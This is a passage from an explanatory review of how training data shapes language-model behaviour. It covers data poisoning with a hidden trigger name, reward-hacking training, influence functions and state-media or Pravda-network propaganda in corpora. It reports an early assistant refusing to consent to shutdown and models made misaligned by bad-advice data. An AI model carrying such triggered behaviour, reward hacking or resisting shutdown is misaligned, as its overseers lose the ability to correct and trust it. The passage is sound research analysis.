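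The main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a copy of itself through data with no visible connection to the trait. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained another copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

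Longer training doesn't explain this. When training on the original 5,000 lists ran for as many steps as training on the full mixture, the model gave no German answers. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. In datasets with a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned.

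The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking. A system prompt in these examples asked the assistant to aim only for a passing score, which is meant to keep the model from cheating when nobody asks it to. After training on 970 such examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before this training. When the researchers replaced four-fifths of the examples with clean ones, leaving about 190 bad ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

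### Why dilution need not lower the effective dose

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so a model trained only on these lists has no evidence about which one goes with German. It tends to associate German with the task, which is the more prominent feature, and so doesn't use German in ordinary conversation, where there are no numbers to continue. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

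They put this into a simple regression model. The fraction *L* of the trait that appears in conversations containing the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones. *q* ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, when they are examples of the same task. The constant *a* represents how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and *c* represents how hard it is to link the trait to the trigger. *c* is much larger because the trigger is a name, which is a small part of the prompt, and the model has to change more to give it a large effect.

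The researchers illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to about 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, *L* cannot exceed about 0.06, however much clean data there is. The formula treats the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, so the poisoned share alone does not determine the effect.

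Their experiments broadly fit the formula. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned the German trait. When general instructions replaced all the clean lists, the model no longer learned it. In the reward hacking experiment, general instructions raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%, less than examples of the same tasks did. Mathematics problems did not raise it. But the formula can't explain why Gemma 3 4B learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

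Clean data can counteract a poison if it applies to the same situations as the poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on subliminal learning without a trigger, in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased model nearly eliminated the transfer of the bias. Clean text on other subjects may do nothing, and clean text that resembles the poisoned text but lacks the trigger can help the poison by teaching the model when the behaviour applies.

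The added clean data strengthened the behaviour only where the trigger was present, which makes the result less alarming for dispositions. Under a normal assistant prompt, the reward hacking model's misalignment rate was 4.5%, almost the same as the untrained model's. But this narrowness could be a problem for a developer who wants a good disposition to appear everywhere. If the documents about good behaviour all share some feature that the rest of the corpus lacks, the model could learn from that contrast to behave well only when the feature is present.

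Nobody has yet tested whether this kind of strengthening occurs in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues finetuned two small language models and found that, with very few poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example each. Poisoned examples are usually far more dilute than that in pretraining data. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus had only one poisoned document per billion tokens, and the model still learned to write gibberish.

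## Tracing a disposition back to training documents

Researchers who plant data know which documents caused the resulting behaviour, but most of a model's dispositions come from text that nobody planted, in a corpus too large to read. Training data attribution starts from a behaviour and works back to the documents that contributed to it. Its main tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and researchers later applied them to neural networks.

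### The slope of the dose-response curve

Suppose a model with parameters *θ* trains on *N* examples. *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) is the loss on example *z*ᵢ, a number that is high when the model predicts the example badly. Training looks for the parameters *θ*\* that minimize the average loss,

*J*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*).

Now give one example *z* an extra weight *ε*, so that training minimizes *J*(*θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*) instead. Setting *ε* to 1/*N* amounts to adding one more copy of the example. The best parameters now depend on *ε*. At a minimum the gradient ∇, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero:

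∇*J*(*θ*\*(*ε*)) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*(*ε*)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to *ε*, and then setting *ε* to zero, gives

*H* (d*θ*\*/d*ε*) + ∇*L* = 0, so d*θ*\*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*.

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. It measures how steeply the average loss rises when the parameters move away from their optimum, and so how firmly the rest of the data holds them in place. If *f* is the output of interest, such as the probability that a model agrees to be shut down, the chain rule gives its influence function:

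d*f*/d*ε* = −∇*f*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*.

From right to left in the formula, ∇*L* is the direction that makes the example harder to predict, and the minus sign reverses it. *H*⁻¹ shrinks the movement in directions that would sharply increase the loss on the other data. ∇*f* converts the movement into a change in the output, and the ᵀ transposes ∇*f* so that the product is a single number.

The calculation is simple for a model with one parameter. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 stories about an AI facing shutdown and learns only the probability *p* that the AI accepts. The AI accepts in 100 stories and resists in 900. The loss is −log *p* for a story in which it accepts and −log(1 − *p*) for one in which it resists, so the average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.1. At that point, the second derivative of the average loss is 0.1/*p*² + 0.9/(1 − *p*)², or about 11.1, and the slope of the loss on an accepting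 story is −1/*p*, or −10. Since *f* is *p* itself, ∇*f* is 1, and the influence is −1 × (1/11.1) × (−10) = 0.9. One more accepting story has a weight of 1/1,000, so *p* should rise by 0.0009. This agrees with the exact new value, 101/1,001, which is about 0.1009.

The formula becomes less accurate as more stories are added. For 100 extra stories, it predicts that *p* will reach 0.19, and the true value is 0.18. For 1,000, it predicts 1.0, but the true value is 0.55.

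An influence function estimates the slope of the dose-response curve at the current dose, so it cannot show where the curve bends. It can therefore miss both saturation, as in this example, and thresholds. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 planted documents and worked with 250, and a slope of nearly zero at 100 would not have revealed that 150 more were enough.

### From one parameter to 52 billion

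*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made the calculation feasible for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model anyone had tried before had 300 million. For the larger models, *H* would have had billions of rows and columns, making it too large to invert directly. The researchers therefore treated each layer separately and approximated its part of *H* by combining two much smaller matrices that a computer can invert.

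Grosse and colleagues also had to change what the formula estimates. The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that the model has reached it. Large networks have many equally good settings, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so *H* may have no usable inverse. They replaced *H* with a related matrix that always has one. The result approximates what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on the document while a penalty kept its parameters and other outputs close to where they were. This local estimate could miss a document that helped the model form a new ability halfway through training.

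Computing a gradient for every document still took a lot of compute, so the researchers scanned only about ten million sequences of 512 tokens, a small part of the corpus, and used each gradient for dozens of questions at once. Retraining without individual documents would also have taken too much compute, so they checked their approximation against the local quantity it estimates, in models of up to 810 million parameters.

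They found that influence was spread widely. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Even the top sequences had little influence in absolute terms. An influence of 0.1 means that one more copy of a sequence would make the model's whole answer about a tenth more probable, and values above that were rare. On this evidence, a typical answer draws on a great many documents rather than a small set.

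### Hal and the man in the desert

Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining text that made a language model's answers to certain questions more probable, including some questions about dispositions. For example, when a user asked an early Anthropic assistant to consent to being shut down, it refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning.

In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which the ship's computer, Hal, says it is sorry that its crew cannot stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Most of the others were science fiction about lifelike machines, often ones that want to survive. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about an Israeli coalition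 government.

Model size made the same difference for a question about making paperclips. A highly influential sequence in the small model was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, while the top sequences in the large model were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the assistant's answers, so they conclude that it was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text at a fairly abstract level.

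This was early support for the hypothesis that Tice and colleagues later tested by pretraining. Their filter, which uses a list of words about AI, would remove text about Hal but not text about the man in the desert, so a model trained on the filtered text could still learn some of the same reluctance to die from stories about people.

The calculations used pretrained models that were smaller than the assistant and had no post-training. They therefore help explain how the assistant became able to give such an answer, but are much less useful for explaining why post-training didn't remove it.

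A sequence had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A story meant to change how a model reacts to shutdown may therefore need to mention the shutdown before the reaction. Training could still teach the association in both directions through processes that a local estimate of influence doesn't capture.

### Checking the method against known causes

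A list of influential documents can look plausible even if those documents did not cause the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores in cases where they knew the cause. They pretrained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with the full data and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For the test items that only the model trained on the full data got right, they checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

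The results depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30% in the largest model, while a standard keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also helps a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

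Models often learned a fact even after researchers removed the direct evidence for it from the training data. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts its corpus supported. A second model, trained without the sentences the researchers had matched to those facts, still got about 400 of them right. The filter may have missed some of the evidence, but models also learn facts by guessing from what usually goes together. A disposition such as honesty isn't stated in a specific set of sentences, so its sources are probably even more spread out.

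The results from Sindlinger and colleagues make it risky to treat a high influence score as more than a lead to investigate, even though they trained with only one random seed and their models were far smaller than the one in which Grosse and colleagues found the thematic matches.

### Wikipedia edits about animals

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) applied attribution to Wikipedia edits meant to change what people read. A volunteer group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, had made 125 edits adding sourced material on animal welfare to 115 articles, many of them about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians.

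The first analysis compared 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles. It scored each section by how closely the parameter changes from training on it matched those that would help Llama 3.1 8B with a given question. Edited sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring sections for questions about animal welfare, but 52% for other questions about the same companies and people, about what chance would produce.

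For the second analysis, the researchers finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and traced the effect of each text through every training step. In all five runs, the ten texts with the most influence on the animal welfare questions were edited sections.

They then finetuned one copy of the model on the edited sections and another on the random passages. The first copy's perplexity on the animal welfare text was 8.4, compared with 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model. The abstract describes this text as held out, but the methods section describes testing the copies on the same two sets of text used to train them.

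These experiments show that training on text about animal welfare helps a model predict text about animal welfare. The researchers acknowledge that anyone else's writing on the subject might have scored as well as the volunteers' edits, since the random passages did not cover it. They also acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot would say. Brazilek and Dunn, one of whom co-wrote the study, later argued for measuring stance directly, because a model's perplexity can fall as it becomes familiar with the vocabulary, without any change in the side it takes.

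The two studies even seem to differ on which kind of writing is most effective. The most influential edits recorded concrete, dated commitments, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027. In Brazilek and Dunn's experiment, concrete sensory detail, such as the sound of claws on metal, weakened the models' preference for pro-animal answers. These are different kinds of detail, so the findings don't strictly conflict, but the text that most improves a model's predictions may not be what most changes its values.

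Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models. They reason that a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 15 times the size of a one-trillion-token corpus, but that developers give Wikipedia about three times its natural weight and repeat it about three times, so the edits are diluted only 15/9, or about 1.7-fold. But the effects they measured came from finetuning on 236 texts, half of which were the edits, rather than from training on a trillion-token corpus. The edits make up a far smaller share of a commercial model's pretraining data, and if they do matter at that scale, it would have to be because the number of documents matters more than their share of the data.

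### Villains in web text

The influence function requires a gradient for each document. Vetter and colleagues used a form of attribution that needs less compute to investigate the origin of the persona features behind emergent misalignment. They finetuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared the models' internal features with those of copies trained on good advice. They then strengthened selected features in the copies trained on good advice to see which ones caused misbehaviour. Strengthening a Gemma 3 27B feature that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" raised the misalignment rate to 62%, whereas finetuning on bad advice had raised it to at most 35%.

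Next they ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 such features. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains and first-person accounts of coercive control. Blogs on all sorts of subjects activated the features for sarcasm and mockery, which suggests that a misaligned persona may come partly from the tone of training documents as well as from stories about wrongdoing.

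This ranking is correlational. A document can strongly activate a feature that the model learned from other documents. The models' own pretraining data is secret, so the researchers used a public corpus of similar web text. They drew equally from 24 topics, so the sample cannot show how much villainous text a normal corpus contains.

When Vetter and colleagues finetuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written documents, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable prompts, never produced clear misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, training on 1,000 of the pairs produced up to 10.4% misalignment with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired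 by random documents in the same model and setting.

So both the content and the form of the documents contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have already created the persona, and that the synthetic pairs only attached it to the assistant. If so, the amount of text needed to attach a persona is a poor guide to the amount needed to create one.

### Equal amounts of bad advice with unequal effects

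Retraining is a stronger test of attribution, and it is practical in finetuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) finetuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They scored each example's influence on misaligned answers, removed a fifth of the examples, and trained again with 12 seeds for each version.

| Training examples | Misalignment rate (approximate) |
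|---|---|
| All 5,900 | 45% |
| Without a random fifth | 45% |
| Without the most influential fifth | 40% |
| Without the least influential fifth | 55% |

The differences were larger when training used only 5% of the data, or about 295 examples. The misalignment rate then ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples were chosen. Training on a random 5% led to slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. The number of bad examples was therefore a poor predictor of misalignment, even though every example was bad advice on the same subject.

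Training once on 1% of the data, about 59 examples, had little effect. But when the researchers repeated the most influential 1% for the usual number of training steps, the model became almost as misaligned as it did with the full dataset. Repeating the least influential 1% barely raised the misalignment rate.

It is unclear why some examples are more influential than others. The influential ones tended to be more confident and more plainly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities, or with a classifier of harmful content, worked less well than choosing them by influence. Some examples may be more influential partly because they better teach the narrow task of giving bad career advice, since models trained on the least influential fifth also learned that task less well.

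*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) changed the output *f* instead. An influence function usually estimates which training data made a particular answer more probable, and the answer's wording can dominate the result. For a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned privacy and speech laws, the standard method identified training data about legal terms and tax relief. When Kowal and colleagues replaced the answer's probability with the activity of an internal direction that represents "evil", the top themes were slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

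They also tested a score that takes much less compute, which measures how strongly each example activates that direction, on a set of human-written conversations. Training on the full set raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of conversations with the safest scores gave the same 67 for instruction following, with an evil score of 0.8. A developer could therefore have avoided most of a small change in disposition without losing the skill the data was meant to teach.

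### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

If small models responded to data as large ones do, researchers could measure a dose-response curve cheaply on small models and apply it to a commercial one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six kinds of test text. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model lower losses generally did the same for the 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much computing power. This held even on tests where the small model's answers were no better than guesses. For the smallest models, the match was weak on two question-answering tests.

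This is encouraging for choosing a corpus, but it is weak evidence about dispositions. Khaddaj and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their largest model is small by current standards. Their correlations also compare how models rank datasets, and two models could rank ten datasets identically even if one needed ten times as much of a given kind of text before its behaviour changed.

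Influence scores match less well between models when researchers look at behaviour. Paulo and colleagues compared scores across ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. For bad advice about cars, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice, it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement. Removing examples based on another model's scores still changed OLMo's misalignment in the expected direction, but usually by less than removing examples based on OLMo's own scores.

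Grosse and colleagues' small model would have been an even worse guide, as it linked the refusal to shut down with bishops. Baines and colleagues' smallest model did not respond to documents that shifted larger ones. A small model can fail to show an effect because it cannot represent the idea that connects the document to the behaviour.

### How documents act together

Attribution gives each document its own score. Adding these scores to estimate the effect of a whole genre assumes that each document has the same effect whatever else is in the corpus. This assumption does not hold in the shutdown example, where the first extra accepting story raises *p* by 0.0009 and each later one raises it by less, because the stories repeat the same lesson.

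*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for every pair of examples in a group, based on the pair's joint effect on the output. Earlier corrections considered only the joint effect on the parameters. The method discounts examples that overlap with ones already chosen, so it selects useful training data better than ranking examples one by one does.

In the shutdown example, such a term helps when the change is small but not when it is large. If the extra stories have a combined weight *ε*, adding the next term of the expansion changes the predicted rise from 0.9*ε* to 0.9*ε* − 0.9*ε*². For 100 stories, *ε* is 0.1 and the predicted *p* is 0.181, which is almost exactly right. For 1,000 stories, *ε* is 1 and the correction cancels the entire predicted rise, leaving the predicted *p* at 0.1 when the true value is 0.55. A correction for pairs is still a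 local estimate, so it is unreliable for a change as large as doubling the amount of a kind of text.

Documents can also strengthen one another's effects. GPT-3 learned from Berglund and colleagues' chatbot descriptions only when the wording varied, and Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists had no effect until the researchers added clean lists. Scoring documents one at a time can't capture either result, because the effect depends on the combination.

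### Removing the documents and pretraining again

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tested attribution by pretraining new models, with toxicity as the behaviour. They first used a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text and found that ranking whole documents by influence worked poorly. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), who use the experiment as their main example in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, report that removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than a tenth. Removing half of the documents cut it by a third but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Common function words and odd tokens in harmless documents had distorted the influence scores.

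Coalson and colleagues then scored each token by its influence on toxic text minus its influence on non-toxic text, and selected dense clusters of high-scoring tokens that made up about 2% of the corpus. Penalizing these tokens during pretraining made models of up to a billion parameters 4 to 10 times less toxic. In this case the small model was a good guide to the larger ones, perhaps because toxicity is visible in particular words. Penalizing the tokens has a stronger effect than removing them, so the improvement overstates how much of the toxicity they caused.

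Matlin and colleagues want developers to use attribution in this way throughout pretraining, mainly to improve models' abilities. They propose that developers work out which property made influential text useful, then test that property on a new corpus. Simply adding more of the same text may not help, because text that helped a model learn something may be redundant once the model has learned it. They would consider the proposal a failure if the resulting rules did no better than filters that take fewer resources, after counting everything used to find the rules. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what makes bad advice potent, which suggests that such a property will be hard to find for dispositions.

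None of these studies removed the documents behind a value or a persona and then pretrained the model again. Vetter and colleagues call this the direct test of their results and say it was beyond their computing budget. Tice and colleagues did pretrain without text about AI, but they selected the text to remove by keyword, so their experiment does not test attribution.

Pretraining a model without the identified documents would show whether they were necessary. If the model still had the disposition, either the attribution scores were wrong or other text had taught the same thing, as happened with many of Sindlinger and colleagues' facts. Removing the documents in stages, and removing random documents of the same total length as a control, would also trace the dose-response curve below the natural dose, which a slope cannot do. Tice and colleagues' training runs cost roughly $35,000 each,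 so five stages with three seeds each would cost about $525,000, not counting the random controls or the attribution.

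## Comparing natural text frequencies with what models say

Researchers can also count how much of a certain kind of text a corpus contains and check whether models trained on that corpus show matching tendencies. This requires no new training run, and the amounts of text are those that real models were trained on. The drawback is that common and rare text differ in more than frequency.

### Counting numbers and facts

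Researchers first used this method on skills and facts. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte open corpus. They gave multiplication problems to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on problems with the most common tenth of the numbers than on those with the least common tenth. For addition, the gap was 17 points. But common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply anyway.

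Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same for facts. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is crude, since only a third of the 300 such documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when its corpus had around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it had around 10,000.

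People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't struggle with rare facts simply because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. Removing them reduced accuracy most on the questions that originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents were responsible for the model's higher accuracy on those questions.

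In a log-linear relation, the response rises by the same amount each time the dose is multiplied by ten. If BLOOM's accuracy followed such a relation exactly between those two points, it would be about

accuracy (%) = 15 + 10 log₁₀ *n*,

where *n* is the number of relevant documents. This gives 25% for 10 documents, 35% for 100, 45% for 1,000 and 55% for 10,000. Adding 90 documents to the first 10 raises accuracy by 10 points, but adding 90 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.4.

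If dispositions worked this way, a few documents on a neglected subject could matter more than thousands on a popular one. That would fit the guess that Tice and colleagues' aligned documents had a large effect because the web contained so little similar text. But the BLOOM figures compare different questions, and don't show how the answer to one question changes as the number of relevant documents grows.

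### Political text and political stances

Opin
ions have no correct answer, so researchers check whether the model leans the same way as the text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for three models whose pretraining corpora do not overlap. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding collections of code and mathematics, and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

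A language model then judged whether the political documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. The dataset's stance on a policy is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* documents support it and *O* oppose it. To measure the models' stances, the researchers collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 combinations of wording and instructions. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the dataset's stances and the model's across the eight policies.

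| Dataset | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3 after this stage | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 after this stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
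| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the pretraining corpora lean in the same direction on every policy and their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Olmo 3's answers would therefore probably correlate with Falcon's corpus about as well as with its own.

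The choice of policies also helps produce a high correlation. The left favours some of them and opposes others, so any left-leaning corpus and any left-leaning model will tend to score high on the first kind and low on the second. The correlation can therefore be high even if a stronger lean in the text doesn't go with a stronger lean in the model. Law and order had the weakest stance in most of the datasets and in most of the models, which is one sign of a closer match.

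Comparing whole models gives a different result. The Pile had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text of any of the pretraining corpora compared, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, was the only model that leaned slightly towards stricter migration rules. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, so this is only weak evidence that the text has no effect. With only three models and such similar corpora, the comparison can't show how a model's views change as that ratio changes. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the models.

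The Olmo 3 results suggest that post-training didn't create the model's political stances from nothing, because the base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished assistant. The base model's stances were weaker, but base models are also bad at following questionnaire instructions, so post-training may have strengthened the opinions or just made the model better at stating them.

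### State-coordinated media in Chinese web text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted text from Chinese state-controlled media in CulturaX, an open corpus of web text that includes 189 million Chinese documents. They searched for wording that matched about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries officially approved content.

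To compare two documents, they counted the five-word sequences in each and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 1 for identical text and 0 for texts that share no five-word sequences. They treated a similarity of 0.2 or higher as a match, because web pages surround an article with advertisements and other material.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording reached the corpus through other pages.

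Waight and colleagues note that the 3.1 million is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this ratio compares the state's wording found on any site with pages from a single domain. When they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way, the ratio was 12.

State-coordinated text can make up nearly a quarter of a corpus's Chinese text about a political subject, but it makes up only 1.64% of all the Chinese text and a much smaller share of the text in all languages. The share within a subject and language may matter most for how a model answers a question about Chinese politics, but these counts can't establish that.

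Companies don't publish their training corpora, so the researchers looked for traces of state-coordinated media in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, but the completion rates don't show how much the text affected what the models say.

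### Training a model on the counted text

To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. One run used scripted news, a second used unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third used other Chinese web pages. Each run covered 64,000 documents, and they saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They gave all the copies the same English instruction training and asked them 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

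After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable almost 80% of the time. The original model's answer was that China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer became that China is a democracy, while training on other web pages left it unchanged.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so only part of the shift is due to the scripts. The 80% figure measures how consistently the answers moved in one direction, so a small shift could produce it as well as a large one. The first saved copy had already been trained on 6,400 documents, so the smallest number that would have been enough is unknown. Waight and colleagues add that the model was trained on these documents last, which probably gave them more influence than they would have had earlier in pretraining.

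### The same question in two languages

The effect of the scripted articles was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with a similar script, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the original language, and picked the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%.

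The gap was wider in larger models. With a language model as judge, the Chinese answer was more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

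No one counted any text for these countries, so the comparison uses a press freedom score as a proxy for the amount of state-influenced text. The difference between languages could also arise without state involvement, because people writing in Chinese may describe China more kindly than people writing in English do. The researchers acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations and base their conclusion on the studies taken together. The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence because it varied the text directly. It shows what such text can do to a small open model, but it doesn't measure how much such text has affected a commercial one.

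### Websites written for chatbots

The operators of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, seem to publish for language models, whereas governments wrote most state media for people. The sites have few human visitors and, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

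The Decoder describes how NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether this was working by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions repeatedly, from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

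Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have published little about. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the propaganda. All 34 citations came from questions about narrow claims rather than the three about widely debunked ones. They argue that if the network had influenced the models through their training data, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

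That last step is doubtful. Under a log-linear relation, planted articles would also have their largest effect on subjects with little other text, so the pattern would look much the same whether the articles reached the model through training or web search. The citations point to search, because a chatbot that links to a page has usually just retrieved it. But at most four of the 21 supporting answers cited a Pravda link as support. The others could have come from training data, from different websites, or from the model going along with the wording of the question.

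Later audits found very different rates. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a study by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from another Russian propaganda outlet. The choice of questions could explain much of the range from 5% to 70%, so none of these rates measures the effect of a given number of articles.

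Asking the same model each question with web search on and off would be more informative. If the model repeated a claim only with search on, its training data would probably not be the cause. Comparing versions of a model trained before and after the articles appeared would then help test whether training on them had an effect.

It is also unclear how many of the articles reach training corpora. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the network in Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. But developers filter that archive before using it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from a model's training data.

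### What a count leaves out

Even an accurate count of documents doesn't measure how varied they are, and repetitive wording kept Berglund and colleagues' models from learning. Scripted articles are often near-copies of one another, but Waight and colleagues suspect that the consistent phrasing of key ideas makes state media easier to learn. Both could be true if a model needs key ideas to be phrased consistently within otherwise varied text.

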